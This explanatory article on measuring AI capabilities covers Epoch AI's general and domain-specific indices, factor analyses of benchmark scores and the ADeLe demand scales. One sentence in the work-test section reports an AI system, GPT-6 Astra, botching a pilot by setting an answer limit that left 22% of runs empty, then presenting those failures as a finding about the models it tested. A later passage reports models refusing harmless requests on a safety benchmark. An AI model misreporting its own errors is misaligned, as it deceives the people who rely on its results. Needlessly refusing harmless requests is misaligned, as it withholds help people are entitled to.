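| B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 8 | −5 |

Before the shift, A looks uneven and B looks perfectly even. Afterwards, both models look much better at coding, and B looks more uneven than A. The shift also raises the difficulty of a coding benchmark from 0 to 5, so the expected scores on it stay at 73% for A and 95% for B. No result on that benchmark could therefore favour one set of numbers over the other.

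Adding the right constant to one domain's scale can make any chosen model look equally able in both domains. For example, adding 1 to the coding scale puts A at 2 in both domains and B at 3 and 4. A standard deviation across several domains has the same weakness, because we can shift each domain's zero separately.

The comparison between the two models survives the shift. A's gap was 1 and B's was 0, a difference of 1. After the shift the gaps are −4 and −5, and the difference is still 1. Either way, A leans towards mathematics by one unit more than B does. Rearranging the subtraction shows why:

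(A's maths − A's coding) − (B's maths − B's coding) = (A's maths − B's maths) − (A's coding − B's coding)

The right-hand side compares the models within each domain, so any constant added to a domain cancels. The earlier comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra worked for the same reason.

### Two units

The unit of each domain is arbitrary too, so we can double every coding ability and difficulty if we also halve the coding slopes. Doing this to the original numbers gives A a coding ability of 2 and B a coding ability of 6, so A's lean towards mathematics exceeds B's by three units instead of one.

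Rescaling one domain can reverse the comparison. Multiplying the coding scale by 0.4 gives A a coding ability of 0.4 and B 1.2. The gap between mathematics and coding ability is then 1.6 for A and 1.8 for B, so B leans more towards mathematics. This can happen because B leads A by one unit in mathematics and two in coding, and which lead is bigger depends on how a unit of mathematics compares with a unit of coding.

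The problem would disappear if A were ahead in mathematics and B were ahead in coding. A would then lean more towards mathematics than B does, whatever the zeros and units of the scales. This conclusion depends only on which model is ahead in each domain, so it is the safest kind of statement about relative strengths.

### How Epoch AI lines up the domains

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics (the Math ECI), software engineering (the SWE ECI) and cybersecurity (the Cyber ECI). *Domain-specific ECI* describes how Epoch AI calculates the first two. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed at their values in the general index, then uses least squares to find the ability that best explains a model's scores on the benchmarks of one domain. If every mathematics benchmark had a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model that scored 73% on each would get a Math ECI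 of 160, whatever its coding scores.

This sets the zero and the unit by convention. The difficulties were all estimated together for the general index, assuming that each model has a single ability, so the domains share a scale. A Math ECI of 160 with a general ECI of 155 means that the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160, and worse than that on the other benchmarks.

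The five-point difference understates the contrast with the model's other skills, because mathematics benchmarks also count towards the general index. If the general index were a plain average and mathematics made up a third of it, the other benchmarks would average 152.5, which is 7.5 points below the Math ECI.

Under this convention, a model counts as even when its profile matches the typical profile of the models tested. Morris and colleagues define jaggedness similarly, but as a departure from the human pattern. Because the comparison here is with other AI models, a weakness they all share doesn't show up. If every model were very good at competition mathematics and very bad at long software projects, the low scores would make the software benchmarks look hard, and each model could still get similar values in both domains.

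Epoch AI also rescales the results using the general index's two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If it does this separately in each domain, each of those two models has the same score in every domain by definition.

The domain indices use less data than the general index. According to Epoch AI, a model needs scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in a domain to get an index for that domain. The general index has a stricter rule.

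To estimate the uncertainty in a model's ability, Epoch AI typically takes 1,000 plausible sets of benchmark difficulties and slopes. For each set, it resamples the model's scores in the domain ten times with replacement, so the same score can appear more than once, and refits the ability each time. If the model has only two benchmark scores, about half of the samples will contain one score twice and leave out the other. The resulting interval can reflect how much those two scores disagree, but not how the model would do on other mathematics benchmarks.

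The Cyber ECI needs a different procedure because the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI adds 34 of them, refits everything with the older least-squares method, and estimates each model's cyber ability from the new difficulties and slopes. The general values shown beside the Cyber ECI come from the published index, so a small difference between a model's two values may come from the two fits rather than the model. Some models, such as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a Cyber ECI but no general ECI.

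### Why the indices can't show which domain is improving faster

Epoch AI warns that the domain indices can't show long-term trends in different domains, because its method makes them all rise at the same overall pace as the general index. This results from the benchmark slopes.

Suppose we know the right way to align the mathematics and coding scales. In an invented model family, mathematics ability rises by two units per generation and coding ability by one, until mathematics makes an unusually large gain in the fourth generation. Each domain has one benchmark, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 on the true scales.

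| Generation | True maths ability | True coding ability | True gap | Maths index | Coding index | Gap between indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A general index fitted to the first three generations uses a single ability per model for both sets of scores. Abilities of −2, −1 and 0 fit the scores perfectly, with a slope of 2 for the mathematics benchmark and 1 for the coding benchmark, so the faster progress in mathematics appears as a steeper slope. When the domain indices keep those slopes and refit the abilities, mathematics and coding each advance by exactly one unit per generation. The indices therefore show every model as equally good at both, although the true gap shrank from two units in favour of coding to zero.

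The scores can't correct the mistake, because a steep slope has two possible causes. The benchmark's questions may be about equally hard, or models may be improving faster than average at the skill it tests. ARC-AGI, for example, has a much steeper slope than WeirdML. Its visual puzzles may be more alike in difficulty than WeirdML's machine-learning problems, or models may have learned to solve them faster, and the fit is the same in either case.

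A sudden change is easier to see. In the fourth generation, mathematics improves by three units instead of two, and the mathematics index moves half a unit ahead of the coding index, assuming the data include enough earlier models to keep the slopes from changing. Epoch AI says that the indices can reveal one-off jumps, or a family of models that goes from underperforming to overperforming in a domain. If all later models kept up the faster pace, refitting would make the mathematics benchmark's slope steeper and remove part of the jump from the index.

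### Claude and GPT in mathematics and software engineering

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) applied the domain indices to Anthropic's models. Claude models had higher SWE ECIs than general ECIs in most generations, including recent ones, and lower Math ECIs. The shortfall in maths may be narrowing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had Math ECIs within one point of their general ECIs, while earlier models had larger gaps. One point is about four weeks of progress for the best models, which gained about 13 points a year in the trend that Ho and colleagues estimated.

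The finding agrees with the weak evidence Ho and colleagues saw in individual benchmarks, but it is only partly independent support because it draws on the same kind of data. The analysis covers only the Claude models with scores on at least two benchmarks in each domain.

Epoch AI notes that its method reflects how hard tasks are for AI models on average, not for people. The choice of comparison models can therefore change a model's profile. Suppose model X scores 73% on both a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark, and could be compared with either of two groups of models.

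| Other models in the data | Estimated difficulty, maths benchmark | Estimated difficulty, coding benchmark | X's maths index | X's coding index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good at both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two units better at maths | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In the second group, a model with a general ability of 0 has an ability of 1 in mathematics and −1 in coding. Its scores make the mathematics benchmark look one unit easier and the coding benchmark one unit harder. X has the same scores in both rows, but it looks equally good at both subjects in the first and two units better at coding in the second. Similarly, some of Claude's apparent weakness in mathematics could come from other developers' models being unusually good at it. This doesn't make the finding wrong, because it compares Claude with other models, but the finding doesn't show that Claude is better at software engineering than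 at mathematics.

A comparison of two particular models is firmer. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these values:

| Model | General ECI | Math ECI | SWE ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Below 170 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra's 170 was a record for the Math ECI, so Claude Fable 5.1's value must be lower. The general values predate Epoch AI's November update, when GPT-6 Astra was at 169, but the comparison needs only values from the same fit.

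Claude Fable 5.1 is two points behind GPT-6 Astra on the general index and three points ahead in software engineering, so it leans towards software engineering by five points more. Epoch AI found that five points on the general index corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. The five-point figure depends on the units, but the direction of the difference doesn't, because GPT-6 Astra is ahead in mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. The benchmarks in each domain could still be a poor sample of the skill, and the three-point lead could be partly noise.

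GPT-6 Astra's Math ECI is six points above its SWE ECI, which means that its advantage over typical models is larger in mathematics than in software engineering. This doesn't mean that it is better at mathematics. If typical models were much better at software engineering than at mathematics, by some standard outside the index, GPT-6 Astra could be too.

### A test on Epoch AI's own work

Models with the same general ECI can differ widely on a particular kind of work. In Hong's November 2026 test, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points on tasks from Epoch AI's work.

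*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains what the scores mean in its account of the previous round, published in October. Epoch AI collected tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the models' work by the standards it applies to people. A model's score is the share of marking-scheme items that its work satisfied. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with 65% each, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

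The October tie and the November gap involve different versions of the models. If the two rounds used the same tasks and standards, Anthropic's best model improved by 17 points in a few weeks while OpenAI's stayed at 65%. These comparisons can detect such a sudden shift in relative strength. But the October results cover only five categories of work, so a few tasks could greatly affect the average.

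The 17-point gap doesn't contradict the tie on the general index. Epoch AI's Bayesian fit initially assumes 10 points of noise. For two equally able models, both expected to score about 73%, this gives each score a standard deviation of about 9 points and the difference between them a standard deviation of about 12.5, so a gap of 17 points or more would occur on about one benchmark in six. The general index would treat most of such a gap as noise, but the gap may be the most useful number available to someone choosing a model for this kind of work.

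Unlike the ECI, the work test has a reference point outside the models. The ECI had no human baseline at launch, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. In the work test, 100% stands for the quality Epoch AI expects of its staff on any task, which allows some statements about one model's skills without comparing it to others. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 was good enough at basic charts by that standard but not at a harder design task. It could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch AI removed that task from the test and now partly automates the work. On the harder task, it produced a cluttered graphic despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style to follow.

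Hong and colleagues also found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that require judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, and then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

The size of these differences is harder to establish. The human standard fixes only one point on the scale, so it shows whether a model is above or below that point in each kind of work but provides no unit for measuring how far. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to automating the task, since it may have satisfied the easier items on the marking scheme and missed the harder ones. A model can therefore score 65% on two tasks and be much further from acceptable work on one than on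 the other.

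## Do benchmark scores reflect one ability or several?

Separate indices for mathematics and software engineering are useful only if models' abilities in the two domains can differ. If a single ability predicted every score, the gap between a model's Math ECI and its SWE ECI would be small or due to noise. Researchers test this by checking how scores correlate across benchmarks for many models.

Like the domain indices, this kind of test can't detect unevenness that all models share. It would find a single ability in the invented model family, although every member was two units better at mathematics than at coding. Finding one ability shows only that the models have similar profiles of strengths and weaknesses.

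### How different benchmarks rank the same models

Rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks rank models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. Epoch AI calculated it for pairs of benchmarks with at least five models in common. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Benchmarks in different categories therefore rank models almost as similarly as benchmarks in the same category do.

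Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart rank similarly on almost any benchmark, because the newer ones are better at nearly everything. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its results can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

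In this invented example, the best model of each generation at mathematics is the worst at coding.

| Generation | Ranks in mathematics | Ranks in coding | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest three models | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | −1 |
| Middle three models | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 | −1 |
| Oldest three models | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 | −1 |
| All nine models | 1 to 9 | 1 to 9 | 0.80 |

The correlation across all nine models is slightly higher than Epoch AI's median for benchmarks in the same category. But among the three newest models, those with more mathematical skill have less coding skill.

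### Looking for components

Principal component analysis rescales the benchmarks so that each has the same average and standard deviation, then finds the weighted sum of them that varies most from model to model, called the first component. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on all of them, every benchmark gets a positive weight and the sum works like a measure of overall ability. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation, and so on.

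How much of the variation the first component captures depends on the number of benchmarks, K, and on how strongly they correlate. If every pair has the same correlation r:

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If every pair among five benchmarks has a correlation of 0.71, the first principal component explains 77% of the variance in scores. It would still explain 20% if the benchmarks were uncorrelated, so the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the number of benchmarks. To decide which components are real, researchers often use parallel analysis, which repeats the calculation on random data with the same number of models and benchmarks. They keep a component only if it explains more variance than nearly all its random counterparts.

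Factor analysis is a related method. It assumes that part of each benchmark's variation is specific to that benchmark, and it analyzes only the variation that benchmarks have in common. Researchers call the results factors, and the percentage reported for each factor is usually its share of this common variation.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a component analysis of the data behind the ECI. The first component captured about half the variation, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar. Among the most heavily weighted benchmarks, they ranged from 0.30 on GPQA Diamond to 0.19 on FrontierMath Tier 4. The second component was borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, such as OSWorld and The Agent Company, and negative weights to FrontierMath Tier 4 and VideoMME, which tests video understanding.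 The five models that scored highest on it were all from Anthropic and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why it is nicknamed "Claudiness".

This pattern fits Epoch AI's later finding that Claude models do better in software engineering, and worse in mathematics, than their general ECI suggests. However, many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled the gaps using the five most similar models, which may have strengthened the patterns already in the data.

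### The rise and fall of a general factor

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether the general factor has changed as AI has developed. His data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but 58% of the possible scores are missing. The main analysis therefore uses the 19 models with scores on all five of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval (a coding test) and GPQA Diamond.

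| Models | Number of models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| All, raw scores | 19 | 90% |
| All, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 77% |
| Released March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| Released April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

To remove the effect of release date, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date, then analysed how far each model was above or below the line. Release date alone accounted for 47% of the variation on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA Diamond. The correlations between benchmarks were all still positive after this adjustment, so the general factor is more than a side effect of newer models being better at everything.

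Krakauer attributes the fall from 92% to 77% to specialisation. In the first period, developers all built larger versions of similar models, and later they turned to different designs, tools and specialised training. But the average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach the ceiling, their scores bunch together, so chance and faulty questions account for more of the differences between them. This could lower the correlations even if the models had not specialised. Seven models in each period are too few to separate the two explanations.

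Krakauer also subtracted the first component and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative. Much of this follows from the arithmetic, though he takes it as evidence of trade-offs between skills. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so subtracting it leaves each model's results relative to its own average. These five differences must add up to about zero, which makes their correlations average about −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

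MATH and GPQA Diamond remained positively correlated after the subtraction (0.59), as did GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53). This hints at a difference between hard reasoning and routine problem-solving, although parallel analysis did not support a second component in any of the samples. For models released after September 2024, the first component's share of the variance fell to 64% on four benchmarks, but only four models had all the scores, too few for parallel analysis.

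### General ability and model size

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied a much larger group, more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. They compared six possible structures, including a single ability for all the benchmarks and a separate, unrelated ability for each. They preferred a combination in which each question depends on a general ability and on one specific to its benchmark:

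log-odds of a right answer = (general slope × general ability) + (specific slope × specific ability) − difficulty

When predicting answers left out of the fit, this structure had an average error of 0.21, compared with 0.23 for a single ability and 0.22 for six unrelated ones. The advantage was small, but the structure lets the researchers study general and specific abilities separately.

General ability rose strongly and consistently with model size, measured in parameters. Most specific abilities barely changed with size, although the one for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, increased. Training methods mattered more than size for some of the others. Tuning models to follow instructions was associated with a much higher specific ability on IFEval, which tests this skill, and a lower one on MuSR, a test of "soft reasoning". Two models with the same general ability can therefore have quite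 different strengths.

These specific abilities matter most at the top of the leaderboard. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by general ability, controlling for differences such as who submitted them, about 90% of the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% remained in that group. The researchers don't attribute all of the change to skill, because it also reflects noise in the scores.

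### The scale affects the number of abilities

The number of factors an analysis finds can depend on whether it uses raw accuracy or log-odds. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. In raw accuracy, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation and tracked model size. In log-odds, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%.

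The thesis argues that the dominant factor mostly reflected model size. But the log-odds analysis produced almost the same three factors whether or not it included size, so the conversion to log-odds broke up the dominant factor.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that log-odds had the opposite effect. He analysed 96 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks in a July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard.

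| Version of the analysis | First factor's share of common variation |
|---|---|
| Raw scores | 74.5% |
| Raw scores, one configuration per model | 90.2% |
| Raw scores, trend over time removed | 59.6% |
| Log-odds | 91.8% |
| Ranks | 94.5% |

One likely reason for the increase is that ordinary correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If one benchmark is nearly saturated and another is still hard, their scores follow a curve even when a single ability determines both. Converting accuracy to log-odds straightens this curve. In the BIG-Bench Hard data, the increase may instead have come from the conversion magnifying small differences between weak models near the guessing floor. An analyst who finds several factors in raw accuracy therefore can't be sure that they are different skills.

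Removing the time trend lowered the share by 14.9 points, but the 95% interval for this change ranged from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise.

Other studies have found between one and eight factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks, also from Artificial Analysis. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) identified several skill-like factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Zhu found eight, and notes that the count depends on the rule for deciding which factors to keep. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the differing counts mainly to changes in the models tested and to sets of benchmarks that are too narrow.

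### Small differences that still help prediction

A second ability can be too small to pass parallel analysis and still improve predictions. Zhu tested this on four benchmarks of professional or multi-step work, including GDPval, which covers tasks from paid jobs. He predicted models' scores on each one from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The extra factors also helped with most of the other eight benchmarks. With linear methods, which predicted best, the gain was larger than chance would suggest, but it disappeared with methods based on decision trees.

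Paquin and Jain also found that, within MMLU, giving each model one ability for science and mathematics and another for everything else predicted held-out answers better than giving it a single ability. This was true even though the two abilities had a correlation of 0.965.

A high correlation can leave room for noticeable unevenness. If two abilities have the same standard deviation across models, the standard deviation of the gap between them is:

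gap = √(2 × (1 − correlation)) × standard deviation of ability

When the correlation between abilities in two domains is 0.965, the typical gap between a model's two abilities is about a quarter of the standard deviation of ability. When the correlation is 0.7, the gap is about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Both gaps are relative to the average model.

Noise also creates gaps between scores, and short tests can make one ability look like several. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) used simulations to check for this in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The paper analysed 29 models' answers to 428 multiple-choice questions in eight subject areas. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variation in the main components, below the 4.2% threshold for evidence of separate abilities. In simulated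 data with only one ability, the labels explained 3.1% on average by chance.

The simulations show that the study would have detected clearly distinct abilities. Smaller differences between abilities remain possible, because the ranking of models varied from subject to subject somewhat more than expected if all subjects measured the same ability.

Safety benchmark scores can reflect more than one ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variation and fitted poorly, while three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises refusals of harmless requests (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). A single ability that improved every score could not describe these models.

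### One underlying skill or many skills improved together

The general factor doesn't explain why scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate and need separate work, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers improve all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

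In the deep world, a weakness should shrink as a model's general ability grows, but in the contingent world it would last until a developer invested in fixing it. The general factor could also weaken in the contingent world if developers chose different priorities.

Epoch AI considers "Claudiness" weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic has focused on coding and its models have not been exceptional at advanced mathematics. Hardy and colleagues' results fit a mixture of the two worlds, with a general ability that grows with model size and some specific abilities that depend on training. Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual skill that developers haven't trained for, then checking whether scores follow general ability. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the training data contained.

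### Putting people and models on four abilities

A single ability is much less plausible once people are compared alongside AI models. With only one ability, a test-taker expected to beat another on one benchmark would be expected to beat them on all benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, skilled people who had or were studying for a PhD in a different field scored 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 92% in OpenAI's September 2026 comparison. The order reverses on ARC-AGI-3, where people reliably score above 90% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

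In August 2026, researchers rebuilt the ECI with four abilities and added nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts. They used multidimensional item response theory, which gives each test-taker several abilities and lets each benchmark weight them differently. The weights take the place of the slope:

expected score = floor + (1 − floor) × σ(weight 1 × ability 1 + … + weight 4 × ability 4 − difficulty)

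The floor allows for guessing, and σ is the same logistic curve as before. Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2, no guessing floor, a weight of 1 on puzzle-solving and a weight of 0.5 on science. A test-taker with an ability of 2 in puzzle-solving and 0 in science scores 50%, and so does one with 1 in puzzle-solving and 2 in science. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge.

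The four abilities correspond to groups of benchmarks. The researchers named them fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI), scientific knowledge and reasoning (GPQA and FrontierMath), agentic capabilities (long tasks such as those in SWE-Bench Pro) and "Legacy QA" (older question-answering tests).

Scores alone often can't determine what the abilities are, because different sets of abilities can predict exactly the same scores. For example, a model with a mathematics ability of 3 and a coding ability of 1 could equally be described as having a general ability of 2 and a lean towards mathematics of 2. Its mathematics score would then depend on general ability plus half the lean (2 + 1 = 3), and its coding score on general ability minus half the lean (2 − 1 = 1).

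The researchers ruled out this particular example by requiring all weights to be positive, but other ambiguities remained. Their table of test-takers and benchmarks was only 6% full, with about six scores per test-taker, and repeated runs of the calculation found two different sets of abilities. They therefore added two assumptions:

- **Human groups.** Experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and a committee is at least as good as any of its members.
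- **Model families.** Each new release in a family is probably better than the one before it, with a larger expected gain if more time has passed. The data can overrule this.

With both assumptions, every run found the same four abilities. The table shows how much worse the other versions were at predicting scores left out of the fit. The differences are in natural log-likelihood, so each extra unit means that a version gave those scores a likelihood about 2.7 times lower.

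| Version | Shortfall compared with the final version |
|---|---|
| One ability | 1,000 |
| Three abilities, both assumptions | 191 |
| Four abilities, human ordering only | 109 |
| Four abilities, no ordering assumptions | 107 |

Four abilities predicted scores far better than one. This comparison includes human groups and tests that people find easy, so it doesn't show how large the gain would be among AI models alone. When the researchers fitted a single ability for their own index, they left out eight of those tests, including ARC-AGI.

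The best models were probably above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning (probabilities between 0.85 and 0.95). On GPQA Diamond, for example, experts in the relevant field scored 81% and the best model scored 95%. The researchers caution that these tests mostly reward broad recall, which is different from doing science.

On abstract puzzles, the best models were probably more able than average people, about as able as skilled generalists, and less able than experts. Much of the experts' lead comes from the assumptions, because the data include no expert results on ARC-AGI or similar puzzles. Science and engineering graduates, whom the researchers count as skilled generalists, scored 98% on ARC-AGI, and the assumed ordering requires experts to be at least as able as them.

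The data also predate GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in September. If models overtake people on puzzles as well as science, the two kinds of test will rank people and models in the same order, even though they measure different abilities.

The human comparisons also depended on the run. Four of the ten runs of the final version produced the same four abilities but placed the human groups differently, mostly on agentic work, where they were about 2.7 units lower on average. In those four runs, the best models would soon pass every human group on agentic work but still trail the average person on abstract puzzles. Both sets of runs fit the scores equally well. The human data are limited because researchers have mostly tested average people on easy benchmarks and experts on hard ones, and there are only a handful of measurements of people on agentic tasks.

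## Can the scale be fixed by the tasks instead of by the models tested?

On the ECI, benchmark difficulties come from models' scores, so they can shift when Epoch AI adds models, and a weakness that all models share doesn't show up. An alternative is to rate what each question demands before any model answers it. A model's ability is then the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, regardless of other models' results.

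### Rating what a question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built a set of scales of this kind, called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Eleven of its 18 dimensions are cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other people's minds, and five are branches of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The other two are volume, which reflects how long a competent person would take, and atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared online or in textbooks.

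The method has four steps:

1. Write a rubric for each dimension, with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high) and three example tasks per level.
2. Have a language model, GPT-4o, rate every question on all 18 rubrics. Zhou and colleagues used 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings.
3. Run the model under test on the questions and, for each dimension, calculate its success rate at each level.
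4. Fit a logistic curve to those success rates. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is the two-parameter one from item response theory, with the rated level in place of an estimated difficulty.

Most questions make several demands at once, so a model may fail a hard chemistry question because of the algebra in it. To limit this, Zhou and colleagues include a question in a dimension's curve only if none of its other demands is at a higher level. For knowledge of the natural sciences, that left 3,785 questions. Meta's open model Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of them correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Adding 500 more copies of each of the 699 level-5 questions would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability.

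The ratings depend on GPT-4o's judgement, so five of the researchers checked a sample of 900. Three people rated each one independently, then agreed on a level. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 counts as good, the people averaged 0.83 with each other before discussion, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 with their agreed levels. This shows that GPT-4o applies the rubrics much as the researchers do, but not that the rubrics describe what makes a question hard for an AI model.

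The ratings also show that benchmark names are a poor guide to content. For 14 benchmarks, the ADeLe Team compared the abilities the designers meant to test with those the questions actually tested, and found no overlap in nine. A gap between scores on a "reasoning" benchmark and a "language" benchmark may therefore have little to do with either skill. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the same model can score above 90% on easy reasoning tests and below 15% on hard ones.

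### Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should predict which ones a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 models. For each model, they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with two methods that use the question's wording, a random forest that takes numerical representations of the words and a small language model fine-tuned for the task.

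The table shows how likely each method is to predict a higher chance of success on a randomly chosen question the model got right than on a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
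| Tasks left out of training | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings do no better than the fine-tuned model, though training on them takes seconds instead of 300 hours on a graphics processor. They do better on new benchmarks, where the predicted success rates were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for the rival methods. Krumdick and colleagues could predict scores only on tasks that other models had already attempted, whereas this method needs only the questions and their ratings.

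Microsoft's summary gives an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That matches GPT-4o's 0.88 in the table, but the table's measure isn't accuracy, and the 0.88 is for familiar tasks. On tasks left out of training, GPT-4o's figure was 0.85. Predictions got much worse for models that reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the measure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the decline to a lack of questions hard enough to make the strongest models fail.

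These predictions use the demand ratings, not the 18 ability scores. They are good evidence that the rubrics capture much of what makes questions hard, but they don't test whether an ability of 4 in one dimension is comparable to an ability of 4 in another.

### Twenty-one models over time

In August 2026, researchers used ADeLe ability scores for 21 models to track AI progress. They combined the 18 dimensions into 10 groups. In each group, they took the models that had the highest score when they were released and fitted a straight line to those scores by release date. The line fitted well in every group except attention. By then at least one model had passed level 5 in every group. In most branches of knowledge, level 5 means graduate-level questions.

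The straight line for volume adds some support for METR's finding that AI models can complete ever longer tasks. Apart from the lowest levels, each level of volume stands for ten times as much human working time as the one below, so a steady rise in level means exponential growth in working time.

The researchers also built a human reference point from 183 questions in TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, using the average success rate of 13- and 14-year-olds on each. They invented a student who solves every question that at least 20% of real students solve and fails all the others, then calculated this student's abilities in the same way as a model's. AI models overtook the invented student between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in all seven groups where a comparison was possible. The invented student only roughly represents a pupil in the top fifth, because each real student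 gets some easy questions wrong and some hard ones right.

The researchers consider the results mild evidence about uneven skill. They think that even if the frontier never becomes smooth, its weakest points are on course to overtake the best people. They found no sign that progress had stalled in any dimension. But gaps can widen, narrow or stay the same while progress is steady everywhere. The leading model can also differ between groups, so these trends don't show how uneven any one model is.

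The 21 models don't include any of Anthropic's Claude models. This probably makes little difference to the trends, since many other leading models are present, but it means the data can't be used to check Epoch AI's finding that Claude models are relatively strong in software engineering. The questions couldn't test that finding even with Claude models included, because they are text-only, models answer them without tools, and none of the 63 tasks involves writing software.

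### Why the profiles may look too even

None of the questions has a rating above 5, so an ability above 5 is an extrapolation. Suppose a model gets 90% of the level 4 questions and 80% of the level 5 questions right. A logistic curve through those two points crosses 50% at level 6.7. If the model had got 85% right at level 5, the curve would cross at 8.7. A difference of five percentage points moves the crossing by two levels because the curve is nearly flat where the data are. Zhou and colleagues steady the fit by assuming that every model scores 0% at level 20, and they give that assumption as much weight as all the real results together. The estimates for the strongest models therefore depend heavily on an unobserved point.

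Some dimensions also have very few questions at the top of the scale. Applied science has 1,390 usable questions at level 5, while modelling other people's minds has 13. A measured difference between a model's abilities in those two dimensions would be much less certain than one between two branches of science.

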